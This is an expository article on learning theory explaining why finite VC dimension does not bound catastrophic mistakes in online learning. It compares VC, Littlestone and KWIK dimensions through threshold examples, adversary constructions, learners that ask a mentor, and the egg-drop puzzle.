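# Why finite VC dimension fails to bound catastrophic mistakes in online learning

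## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and three measures of a hypothesis class

Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how many examples an algorithm needs, or how many errors it makes, before it can reproduce an unknown rule. Its best-known quantity is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of candidate rules is. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it in 1971. When the VC dimension is finite and the data come at random from one fixed source, an algorithm that has seen enough examples rarely errs.

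Online learning drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed source. Inputs arrive one at a time, the learner must respond to each before seeing the next, and later inputs need not resemble earlier ones. In the worst case, an adversary picks them. Theorists know a good deal about this setting too, but most of their results assume that errors are mild enough to learn from. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study the case where errors can be catastrophic. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle, and point out that learning by trial and error works only where no such harm is possible. For a learner that faces irreparable harm, the total number of errors matters, and finite VC dimension does not limit that number.

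### The protocol

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a known set of candidate rules, each of which maps inputs to one of two labels, 0 and 1. One can read the labels as actions: keep going or brake, wait or treat. One rule in H is the true one, and the learner does not know which. The assumption that the true rule is in H at all goes by the name of realizability. Play then runs for T rounds, where T is the horizon:

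1. An input arrives.
2. The learner either acts, by committing to 0 or 1, or asks a mentor, a supervisor who shows the correct action for this input before the learner does anything.
3. Feedback follows. At the least, the learner gets the mentor's answer on the rounds when it asked.

A mistake is a round on which the learner acts without asking and its action differs from the true rule's. A query is a round on which it asks. Much of the literature instead describes a query as abstaining, or as answering "I don't know" and then receiving the label, which is equivalent.

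A learner could avoid all mistakes by asking on every round, but then it would never take over any of the work. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the number of queries to be sublinear in T, so that the share of rounds with a query goes to zero as T grows.

The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit every label seen so far, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which members of the version space still differ. Outside that region the learner can act safely, because the true rule is in the version space and all its members give the same answer. Inside it, both labels are consistent with everything the learner has seen, so either guess could be wrong.

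Realizability, the assumption that some hypothesis in the class labels every input correctly, matters here. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) studies labels that depart from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. It shows that even when the class has a single member, so the learner only has to discover the exceptions, an adversary can make any learner with a budget of fewer than l mistakes abstain as often as the adversary likes. One possible exception is therefore enough to make a learner that is allowed no mistakes abstain forever. The failures of VC dimension occur even when the true rule is in the class.

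### Why a falling error rate is not enough

Online learning usually measures performance by regret, which is the learner's number of mistakes minus the number that the best hypothesis in the class would have made. The usual goal, as Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz put it in *Agnostic Online Learning*, is regret that grows sublinearly, so that the average per round goes to zero. Under realizability the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, so regret equals the number of mistakes, and a learner that makes √T mistakes in T rounds meets the goal. That seems right for a spam filter, where a thousand misfiled messages in a million is a rate of 0.1%, and the rate keeps falling as more messages arrive.

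Suppose that each mistake is fatal with probability p. The chance of surviving M mistakes is then (1 − p)^M. If p is 1%, the spam filter's chance of surviving its thousand mistakes is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. A longer run lowers the chance of survival even as the error rate improves. Over four million rounds, the same learner makes two thousand mistakes, so its error rate halves to 0.05%, but its chance of survival drops to about one in 500 million.

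Plaut and colleagues build this into the objective. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. They multiply the payoffs instead of adding them, as standard theory does, because the product is the probability of getting through all T rounds without catastrophe. Their regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. They want it to be subconstant, meaning that the learner's total extra chance of catastrophe goes to zero as T grows. Low regret is meaningful only if the mentor is nearly always safe, because it is trivial to achieve against a mentor who is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually.

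The learner's chance of survival is a product, but the sum of its risks bounds it on both sides. If r₁, …, r_T are the risks in successive rounds, the chance of survival lies between 1 − (r₁ + … + r_T) and e^−(r₁ + … + r_T), so survival is nearly certain exactly when the sum is near zero. A sublinear or even bounded sum is not enough. For example, five mistakes at 1% risk each lower the learner's chance of survival by almost 5%, even if it never makes a sixth. If each mistake carries a fixed risk p, the expected number of mistakes must therefore go to zero as the horizon grows. Alternatively, the risk per mistake can shrink as the horizon grows, but that requires a further assumption such as locality, under which the mentor's action for a nearby input is nearly safe for the current one.

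### VC dimension

A class shatters a set of k inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Suppose a class contains four hypotheses, which label two inputs, a and b, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The class shatters this pair, but four hypotheses can't shatter three inputs, which have eight possible labellings, so its VC dimension is 2.

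Finite VC dimension d gives a guarantee when inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which can be any distribution and need not be known to the learner. After n labelled examples, a good learner's chance of error on the next input is roughly d/n. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) states the standard division, in which finite VC dimension is enough for random inputs, but a finite worst-case mistake bound on adversarial inputs requires a stronger condition that even thresholds on the real line fail to meet.

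Finite VC dimension does not bound catastrophic mistakes because its guarantee is an average over the same source that supplied the examples. A learner can be badly wrong about inputs that the source almost never produces without any visible effect on its error rate, and an adversary can send only those inputs. Even on random data, the guarantee bounds the error rate and not the total number of mistakes. Adding up d/1 + d/2 + … + d/T gives about d times the natural logarithm of T. For d = 1 and a million rounds, that is around fourteen mistakes, which is few by ordinary standards. But the sum grows without limit as T increases, and the first mistake ends the run if every mistake is a catastrophe.

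### Littlestone dimension

An adversary who watches the learner can choose each input based on the earlier labels, so Nick Littlestone's 1988 measure replaces the fixed set of inputs with a tree. Each internal node holds an input and has two outgoing edges, one for label 0 and one for label 1. All branches have the same length, and for every branch some hypothesis in H agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are such trees of every depth.

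Four thresholds make a small example, which Zhang and Chaudhuri also use. For i = 1, 2, 3, 4, let hᵢ give label 1 to every number up to i and label 0 to every larger number. No threshold gives 0 to one number and 1 to a larger one, so the class shatters no pair, and its VC dimension is 1. But the class does shatter a tree of depth two, with the number 3 at the root. Label 1 leaves h₃ and h₄, which differ on 4, and label 0 leaves h₁ and h₂, which differ on 2. With 4 and 2 at the two lower nodes, each of the four branches fits a different hypothesis.

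The adversary follows the tree. It shows the learner 3 and announces the opposite of the learner's answer, then shows 4 or 2, depending on the announced label, and again announces the opposite. The learner has now made two mistakes. The adversary's labels are allowed because one threshold fits both. The adversary cannot force a third mistake, since a tree of depth three has eight branches, each needing its own hypothesis, and the class has fewer than eight hypotheses. The same counting argument shows that the Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

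Littlestone also proved the converse, that some learner never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. For each input, this learner splits the version space by label and predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the version space has dimension d, the two parts cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current input would give a tree of depth d + 1. A mistake leaves the learner with the part it did not choose, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and after d mistakes the disagreement region is empty. The Littlestone dimension therefore equals the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

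Randomizing the learner's predictions has limited benefit. If the adversary follows a random path down the tree, any learner that has to answer has a one-half chance of being wrong at each node, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the expected number of mistakes is still at least half the dimension.

### KWIK dimension

In the KWIK model, named by Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) in *Knows What It Knows*, the learner must either answer correctly or ask by saying "I don't know", and we count how many times it says "I don't know". They listed as an open problem whether some "dimension" of a hypothesis class could yield bounds on that number.

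With two labels and no noise, a learner that must not err can answer outside the disagreement region but has to ask inside it. The KWIK dimension is therefore the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input lies in the disagreement region that remains once the learner knows the true labels of the earlier inputs.

Consider four inputs, exactly one of which has label 1, and four hypotheses, one for each possible position of that label. The adversary shows the first three inputs in turn. A learner that must not make mistakes has to query each label, and each time the answer is 0. Only one hypothesis then remains, so the KWIK dimension is 3. A learner allowed to make mistakes could instead answer 0 throughout and make a single mistake. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the general version in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*. With one marked string among the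 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, one mistake suffices, but a learner that makes none may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

No finite class H needs more than |H| − 1 queries. Li and colleagues obtain this bound by observing that each query settles a disagreement and so eliminates at least one hypothesis. The worst case arises when every collection of two or more surviving hypotheses has some input that separates exactly one of them from the rest. Marked points and thresholds both have this property. For the four thresholds above, the adversary presents 2, then 3, then 4, and makes the true label 1 each time. The learner cannot use the binary search that makes thresholds easy when it chooses its own queries, because here the adversary chooses the order.

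An adversary can force a learner to err or ask on far more rounds when no mistakes are allowed than when even one is. Zhang and Chaudhuri calculate this number of rounds exactly for n thresholds and a budget of k mistakes. It is the largest t for which a set of t elements has at most n subsets of size k + 1 or less. If mistakes are irreparable, none can be allowed, and the number for a thousand thresholds is 999. It falls to 44 with one mistake allowed and 18 with two. With no restriction on mistakes, it is the Littlestone dimension, which is 9.

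Research on reinforcement learning uses the same count under another name. In *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) define the combinatorial eluder dimension as the length of the longest list of inputs such that, at each one, some hypothesis disagrees with the true rule after agreeing with it on all the earlier inputs. An input is in the disagreement region exactly when such a hypothesis exists, so the eluder dimension equals the KWIK dimension. Their main result about the eluder dimension is that it is finite if and only if two other numbers are, one measuring the largest pattern of marked points in the class and the other the largest pattern of thresholds. This explains why both patterns keep coming up.

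Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, observes that every infinite class has infinite eluder dimension. Two members of an infinite class differ on some input, and that input divides the class into two parts, at least one of them infinite. If the true label keeps an infinite part, the same step can be repeated without end, and each repetition requires another query. So for an infinite class, however simple, no fixed number of queries is enough to guarantee zero mistakes against chosen inputs.

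### How the three compare

On any class, the VC dimension is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is at most the KWIK dimension.

For the first inequality, if H shatters the inputs x₁, …, x_d, we can build a tree with x₁ at the root, x₂ at both nodes of the second level, x₃ at all four nodes of the third, and so on. Each branch of this tree is a labelling of the d inputs, and some hypothesis in H produces it because H shatters them. The tree has depth d, so the Littlestone dimension is at least d. The VC dimension is the greatest depth an adversary can reach if it must fix its inputs in advance, and the Littlestone dimension can be larger because it lets the next input depend on the last label.

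For the second, suppose a learner never errs and asks at most B times. If it guesses whenever it would have said "I don't know", and still receives the true label afterward, it can be wrong only on those rounds, so it makes at most B mistakes. Balsubramani (2015) gives this conversion in a one-line proof in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, so B is at least that large.

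Each inequality is strict for at least one of the three small classes:

| Class of four hypotheses | VC | Littlestone | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every labelling of two inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One marked point among four | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These gaps are only one or two, but on infinite classes both can be infinite. The class of thresholds on the line has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep narrowing the range where the cut-off could lie. The class of functions that mark a single point has Littlestone dimension 1 but infinite KWIK dimension.

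### Who sees which label

Published models differ in what the learner finds out when it acts without asking. In the mentor model of Plaut and colleagues, it finds out nothing, because labels come only from queries. They justify this by noting that in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The original KWIK protocol also reveals the label only after the learner says "I don't know". Sayedi and colleagues, and later Zhang and Chaudhuri, use a variant that reveals the true label after every round.

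The two conventions agree for a learner that never errs, as Balsubramani notes, because it already knows the right label whenever it acts. They differ once mistakes are possible. The earlier learner, which answers 0 on four inputs until it learns from a mistake which one is marked, errs only once if it sees every label. If it sees labels only when it queries, it never finds out about the mistake, and an adversary can make it err on every round by repeatedly sending the marked input.

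Impossibility results for the generous variant also hold in the mentor model. A learner that sees every label can ignore the ones it did not ask for, so it can imitate any learner that sees less. If an adversary can force a certain number of mistakes or queries on every learner with full labels, it can also force them on every learner that gets labels only from a mentor. Guarantees for the generous variant do not carry over to the mentor model, so an algorithm that relies on being told about its own mistakes needs a new analysis or design before it can work with a mentor.

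A third convention, the "censored feedback" of Blanchard and colleagues, is the reverse of the mentor model. The learner sees the label when it makes a prediction but not when it abstains.

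## Thresholds without help: every prediction can be made wrong

Thresholds on the line show the first gap between the three measures. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. For each cut-off c in that range, one hypothesis labels every input up to and including c as 1, and every larger input as 0. For example, the input could be a truck's weight, c the heaviest load an old bridge can bear, and label 1 the decision to let the truck cross. The learner has no mentor here. It must answer 0 or 1 on every round, and it then sees the true label.

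### Why the VC dimension is 1

A single input, say 0.5, can get either label, because c = 0.7 gives it a 1 and c = 0.2 gives it a 0. So the VC dimension is at least 1.

Thresholds can label two inputs in only three of the four possible ways because, as with the four thresholds earlier, no cut-off gives label 0 to one input and label 1 to a larger one. The class therefore shatters no pair, and its VC dimension is exactly 1.

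With more inputs, thresholds produce an even smaller share of the possible labellings. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible labellings, and thresholds produce 11 of them, one for each place the cut-off can fall.

### The halving adversary

The adversary keeps track of the interval of cut-offs that fit every label so far, which at the start is the whole range from 0 to 1. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary presents the midpoint m of the interval.
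2. The learner answers, and the adversary announces the other label.
3. If the announced label is 0, the cut-off must be below m, so the adversary keeps the lower half. If it is 1, the cut-off is at m or above, and the adversary keeps the upper half.

Here are five rounds against a learner that happens to answer 1, 0, 0, 1, 0:

| Round | Input | Learner's answer | True label | Cut-offs still possible |
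|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 up to, but not including, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 up to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 up to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 up to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0 | 1 | 0.40625 up to 0.4375 |

The learner has been wrong on all five predictions, yet a single threshold fits all five labels. For example, the cut-off 0.42 gives label 1 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.40625, and label 0 to 0.4375 and 0.5, as in the table. Some threshold fits all the labels however long the game goes on. The left end of the interval is always the largest input with label 1 so far, or 0 if there is none. A cut-off at that left end fits every label, since all the inputs with label 1 are at or below it and all the inputs with label 0 are above it.

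The adversary doesn't have to wait for the learner's answer before choosing each label. A deterministic learner's answers follow from its algorithm and the history, so anyone who knows the algorithm can work out the whole table in advance, fix the cut-off at 0.42, and report the labels truthfully. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, states his lower bound in this form: for every deterministic algorithm, there is a fixed rule and a fixed list of inputs on which it makes the full number of mistakes. The same list could also come up by chance, without an adversary.

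### The tree of midpoints

The mistake tree for this strategy has 1/2 at the root. The edge for label 0 leads to 1/4 and the edge for label 1 leads to 3/4. The third level holds 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and level k holds the odd multiples of 1/2^k. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the same tree and points out that any interval with two different endpoints has a midpoint, so the tree can always grow by another level.

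The five rounds in the table follow the branch 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. These digits form the binary fraction 0.01101, which equals 0.40625, the left end of the final interval. Each mistake therefore gives the learner one more binary digit of the cut-off, and a real number has infinitely many digits.

The number of mistakes depends on who picks the order of the inputs. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* puts the number at only two for the same class when the learner picks the order. A learner that moves along the line can make a mistake only where the label changes.

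### From N thresholds to a continuum

When only N cut-offs are possible, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is log₂ N, rounded down. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives a short proof and credits the original result to Maass and Turán. Littlestone's example has 2ⁿ thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1, where the VC dimension is 1 but an adversary can force n mistakes.

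The proof tracks the thresholds consistent with the labels so far, which always form an unbroken run. An input inside a run of s thresholds cuts it into two shorter runs, of s₁ and s − s₁. Let L(s) be the number of mistakes that an adversary can force from a run of s. When one threshold is left, the learner knows every label, so L(1) = 0. In a longer run, the adversary forces a mistake by declaring the learner's prediction wrong, but the learner can choose its prediction so that the run allowing fewer further mistakes is the one that remains. So L(s) is 1 plus the smaller of L(s₁) and L(s − s₁), with the cut chosen to make that smaller value as large as possible. Cutting the run in the middle is best for the adversary, so it can force one mistake for each time that N can be halved before a single threshold is left.

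The interval from 0 to 1 contains 2^k different thresholds for every k, so the class of all thresholds on it has Littlestone dimension at least k for every k, and therefore infinite. The VC dimension is 1 for all of these threshold classes, whether they contain two thresholds or a continuum.

When a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, no mistake bound holds in advance, but some learner may still make only finitely many mistakes on every sequence. Thresholds on [0,1] don't allow even this. Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Online Classification with Predictions*, use an example that does, where the cut-off is a whole number with no upper limit and inputs at or above it have label 1. A learner can answer 0 until it makes its first mistake. If that happens at the input x, the cut-off is one of the numbers from 1 to x, and binary search finds it with at most log₂ x further mistakes. The total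 is finite on every sequence, but no bound holds in advance because the adversary chooses x. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) proves that some learner makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence if and only if the class has no single tree of infinite depth. The whole-number thresholds have trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, whereas the tree of midpoints for thresholds on [0,1] is infinite, so the mistakes there can continue forever.

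The milder kind of infinity is hardly better for a learner that must avoid catastrophe. If the number of mistakes can't be bounded in advance, the learner's chance of survival has no guaranteed lower bound either.

The problem extends beyond thresholds. A rule that divides a higher-dimensional space with a flat boundary acts as a threshold along any line that crosses the boundary, so the class of such rules also has infinite Littlestone dimension. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) calls the classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived", giving as an example the class of functions that are nonzero on at most k inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that researchers usually read Littlestone's characterization as a negative result because even simple classes such as thresholds have infinite Littlestone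 dimension.

### What Littlestone's algorithm would need

Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts the label whose part of the version space has the larger Littlestone dimension. Littlestone proved that it is optimal for finite classes, and Zhang and Chaudhuri state the result for classes of any size.

The Standard Optimal Algorithm improves on the simpler halving algorithm, which predicts the majority label among the surviving hypotheses. Both make at most log₂ N mistakes on N thresholds, but Littlestone gives a class of nine functions on eight inputs where the halving algorithm can make three mistakes and the Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than two.

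For thresholds on [0,1], the Standard Optimal Algorithm cannot choose a label by comparing Littlestone dimensions. When the input 0.5 arrives, label 0 would leave the cut-offs below 0.5 and label 1 would leave the rest. Both parts have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the comparison is a tie. However the algorithm breaks the tie, the adversary announces the other label, and the remaining part still has infinite dimension. In a finite-dimensional class, each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, which limits the number of mistakes, but here the dimension stays infinite.

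Stretching the last interval in the table, from 0.40625 to 0.4375, by a factor of 32 gives back the original problem, apart from the single cut-off at the top. The class that remains after five mistakes therefore still has VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner knows the cut-off more precisely than before, but the adversary can continue however short the interval becomes.

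### A learner that tosses coins

The halving adversary needs to predict the learner's answer, and a learner can prevent that by randomizing. The adversary can then randomize too, and *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) gives the construction.

Before the game, the adversary tosses a fair coin for each of the T rounds and records the results as bits y₁ to y_T. The first input is 1/2. Each later input lies to the right of the previous one if the previous round's bit is 1, and to the left if it is 0. The first step has length 1/4, and each later step is half as long as the one before. The true cut-off is the point where input T + 1 would have been.

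Each coin is the correct label for its input. If coin t is 1, the sequence moves right from x_t. All the later steps together are shorter than this step, so they can't bring the sequence back to x_t. The cut-off therefore lies to the right of x_t, and the label of x_t is 1. Likewise, a 0 puts the cut-off to the left of x_t and makes the label 0. The coins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 give the five inputs in the table, with the cut-off at 0.421875.

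When x_t arrives, its position depends only on the earlier coins, so it carries no information about y_t. The learner is right with probability one half whatever it predicts, so its expected number of mistakes over T rounds is T/2. This is an average over all coin sequences, so for any learner, some sequence, with its corresponding cut-off, produces at least T/2 expected mistakes.

The chance of making no mistakes in T rounds is 1/2^T, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. If each mistake is fatal with probability p, the chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − p/2)^T, or about one in 150 when p = 1% and T = 1,000.

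Randomizing can avoid at most half of the mistakes, and sometimes fewer. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the exact value for any class, using mistake trees whose branches may now differ in length. A random walk starts at the root of such a tree and follows a coin toss at each node until it reaches the end of a branch. The best possible expected number of mistakes is half the average length of this walk, in the tree where that average is largest. With three thresholds, for example, the adversary can use a tree that stops after one step on one side and after two on the other. The average walk has length 1.5, so the learner must expect 0.75 mistakes, compared with one for a deterministic learner. For N thresholds, Daga and Ramu calculate that the value is half of log₂ N when N is a power of two and rises linearly between consecutive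 powers.

### A learner that sees the inputs in advance

The coin-tossing adversary fixes all its inputs before the game starts, so it does not need to react to the learner. But it must keep the list secret, because a learner with the whole list could infer every label except the last. For example, if the second input is larger than the first, the first label must have been 1.

The adversary needs a different list against such a learner. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) uses "dyadic order", which for thresholds on [0,1] is 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on. At each level, exactly one input falls inside the interval of possible cut-offs, and the adversary can force a mistake on it. Earlier labels determine the labels of the other inputs. The first k levels contain 2^k − 1 inputs, so the adversary can force k mistakes in that many rounds, or ten mistakes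 in 1,023 rounds.

Knowing the inputs in advance cuts the number of mistakes from 1,023 to ten. It also allows a bound based on the VC dimension, d. Raman and Tewari cite a general result that a learner with this knowledge makes at most on the order of d·log₂ T mistakes. But this bound still grows with the horizon, T, and few learners know all their inputs in advance.

### Does the adversary need infinite precision?

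The obvious objection is that no real input has unlimited digits. The input in round t of the halving game needs t binary digits, so a game of a thousand rounds needs inputs with a thousand. If the inputs are positions along a one-metre rod, 33 halvings reach the width of an atom. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, attribute the infinite number of mistakes to the "infinite resolution" of the adversary's sequence, which they consider an unreasonable power for a real opponent. They show that even a tiny amount of random noise in the inputs restores sublinear regret.

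In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) derive a mistake bound for an adversary with limited precision, which may present an input x only if every point within distance τ of x has the same label. For thresholds on the range from 0 to B, the deepest mistake tree then has depth about log₂(B/τ) − 1. On [0,1], this allows 8 mistakes when τ is a thousandth and 18 when τ is a millionth. The paper also shows that a version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this bound, because with limited precision every mistake lowers the dimension.

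The same thing happens if the cut-off has to lie on a grid:

| Possible cut-offs | VC dimension | Mistakes forced on a deterministic learner | Expected mistakes forced on a randomized learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 4.98 |
| 1 million | 1 | 19 | 9.95 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 29 | 14.93 |
| All of [0,1] | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The objection is a good defence of ordinary online learning. Nineteen mistakes in many millions of rounds hardly matter for a spam filter, and a grid of a million points is fine enough for most purposes.

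The bound of nineteen mistakes is much weaker when mistakes are irreparable. If each mistake has a 10% chance of being fatal, the learner has about a 13.5% chance of surviving all nineteen. If every mistake is a catastrophe, the precision of the cut-offs hardly matters, because the adversary needs only two possible cut-offs and one input between them to force the first mistake.

The objection also doesn't make the VC dimension a bound on mistakes, because measuring the inputs a thousand times more finely adds about ten mistakes while the VC dimension stays at 1. The VC dimension does affect how quickly the number of mistakes grows with the resolution. For thresholds, doubling the number of possible cut-offs adds one mistake. Unions of j intervals have VC dimension 2j, and Daga and Ramu prove that, on all but the smallest grids, doubling the resolution adds exactly 2j mistakes, one for each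 end point. Calculating the total from that rate also requires knowing how fine the grid is.

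## Thresholds with a mentor: wrong or asking on every round

The obvious remedy for a learner that can get every threshold label wrong is to let it ask for help. Suppose that before any truck crosses, the learner can ask an engineer who knows the bridge's exact weight limit. She always answers correctly, but only about that truck. If the number of possible cut-offs is finite, the learner can avoid every mistake by asking many questions. If the cut-off can be any real number, an adversary can make the learner err or ask on every round.

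### The enumeration algorithm

Li and colleagues describe a method that never errs, the enumeration algorithm. It starts with the whole class as its version space and handles each input in three steps:

1. Work out the label that each surviving hypothesis gives the input.
2. If all the labels agree, act on that label.
3. If they differ, ask the mentor, then delete every hypothesis that gave the other label.

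Each query deletes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, hence the bound of |H| − 1 queries.

For the bridge, suppose weights come in steps of 50 kg and the limit is one of the 1,000 steps up to 50 tonnes. The learner only has to remember two weights, those of the heaviest truck the engineer has let cross and the lightest she has stopped. It lets through anything up to the first weight, stops anything from the second upward, and asks about every weight in between.

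Li and colleagues compare enumeration with plain memorization, which asks about each new input once and repeats the answer if the input returns. In their example, one of a bar's n patrons starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner wants to predict which groups of patrons will fight. With 20 patrons, there are more than a million groups to memorize but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 379 queries. N thresholds, however, differ on only N − 1 inputs, and both methods make N − 1 queries in the worst case.

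The guarantee of no mistakes depends on realizability, and the learner may not detect when that assumption fails. The algorithm of Li and colleagues includes a check that reports a problem if no hypothesis survives. With two labels, the check never reports one, because the learner asks only when both labels still have support, and either answer then leaves at least one survivor. If the bridge also failed under certain light trucks, perhaps because of their axle spacing, a learner that considers only thresholds would let those trucks cross without asking.

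### Sweeping the cut-offs in order

The adversary's strategy against four thresholds works for any number of them. If the possible cut-offs are numbered from 1 to N and the true one is N, the adversary presents the inputs 2, 3, …, N in order. At input j, the engineer's answer is 1 and rules out only the cut-off j − 1, so the learner asks N − 1 times.

With 1,000 cut-offs, the learner asks 999 questions and gets the same answer each time. Even on the first question, 999 of the 1,000 cut-offs would let the truck cross. But a learner that must never err cannot let it cross without asking, because the remaining cut-off could be the true one.

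The sweep can arise without an opponent, for example if hauliers add 50 kg to their load after each successful crossing.

Binary search would find the limit with ten questions, but the learner does not choose which weights arrive. Input precision therefore matters far more to a learner that never errs than to one that guesses. Weighing trucks in steps of 25 kg instead of 50 kg adds one mistake to the worst case of a learner without a mentor, but it raises the worst-case number of queries for a learner that never errs from 999 to 1,999. On the one-metre rod divided down to the width of an atom, a learner that guesses makes at most 33 mistakes, while one that never errs could need 8.6 billion queries.

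A mentor solves the problem when the possible cut-offs lie on a fixed, coarse grid. The learner makes no mistakes and eventually stops asking. 999 queries are 0.1% of a million rounds, and that share falls as the number of rounds grows. But if there are as many possible cut-offs as rounds, the learner may have to ask on all but one round.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues calculate how much the number of queries falls if the learner is allowed up to k mistakes. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that such results require the learner to see the true label after every round.

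With one allowed mistake and 1,000 hypotheses, the learner's cutoff is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6. When an input splits the version space, the learner counts the hypotheses on the smaller side. It predicts the larger side's label if that count is at most 31, and asks the mentor otherwise.

Every query before the first mistake deletes at least 32 hypotheses, so there are at most 31 such queries. A mistake leaves only the smaller side, which has at most 31 hypotheses, and enumeration then needs at most 30 more queries. The total is at most 61 queries, compared with 999 when the learner is allowed no mistakes.

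The general version, with k allowed mistakes, uses |H|^(k/(k+1)) as the dividing line and lowers it after each mistake. The learner makes at most |H|^(1/(k+1)) queries before the first mistake. That mistake leaves at most |H|^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses and k − 1 allowed mistakes. Repeating the argument adds at most k·|H|^(1/(k+1)) queries, for a total of at most (k+1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For 1,000 hypotheses, the limit is 63 queries with one allowed mistake, 30 with two and 22 with three.

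### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues connect their bound to a well-known puzzle in which someone with a few identical eggs wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. An egg can be dropped repeatedly until it breaks. With a single egg, the only method guaranteed to find the floor is to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time.

*The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) explains why eight drops are enough with two eggs and 36 floors. We drop the first egg from floor 8, then from floors 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36 until it breaks. We then drop the second egg from the skipped floors, one by one. The steps between the first egg's floors shrink by one each time because each drop of the first egg leaves one fewer for the second.

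A floor corresponds to a cut-off, and a broken egg to a mistake. A learner with k allowed mistakes corresponds to a player with k + 1 eggs. A player with one egg left is like a learner that has used up its mistakes and faces the one-by-one sweep. In the egg game, the player chooses each test to finish quickly, whereas in the learning game, the adversary chooses each test to prolong the game. The numbers are still almost the same, because in both games the best choice balances the two possible outcomes.

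In *Egg Drop Problems*, Cao, Chen and Miller (2026) study a simpler strategy with equal steps and prove a bound of the same form as Sayedi and colleagues'. With e eggs and N floors, the strategy needs at most e·N^(1/e) drops, rounded up. For two eggs and 36 floors, the bound is 12, though dropping the first egg from every sixth floor takes at most 11. Shrinking the steps reduces the maximum to eight. Similarly, Sayedi and colleagues note that adjusting the dividing line after every input lowers their bound for one mistake from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), or from 63 to about 45 for 1,000 hypotheses.

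### The extended Littlestone dimension

Zhang and Chaudhuri replace these bounds with an exact count for any class. Their extended Littlestone dimension, ELdim(H, k), is the number of rounds on which an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make a mistake or a query, if the learner guarantees at most k mistakes.

The definition extends Littlestone's mistake tree by having the adversary mark one of the two branches at each internal node as the mentor's answer. Each internal node still holds an input and has one branch for each label. For each path, some hypothesis still fits all its labels, but paths may now differ in length. If the learner predicts, it makes one mistake and play follows the branch for the opposite label. If it asks, play follows the marked branch. ELdim(H, k) is the largest m such that, in some tree, every path with at most k mistakes has length at least m.

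For the thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4, one such tree has 2 at the root and then 3 and 4, with label 1 as the marked branch each time. A learner that may not err has to ask at all three nodes, so ELdim(H, 0) is 3. A learner with one allowed mistake can predict 1 at the root, and if that is wrong, the threshold must be at 1 and the game is over. The adversary does better against this learner by starting at 3, because either label then leaves two possible thresholds. Even so, it can force only two rounds in which the learner errs or asks.

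Whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree, the optimal learner compares how many more rounds the adversary could force if the learner predicted 0 and were wrong, if it predicted 1 and were wrong, and if it asked the mentor. It picks the option with the smallest number, but once it has used up its allowed mistakes, it always asks.

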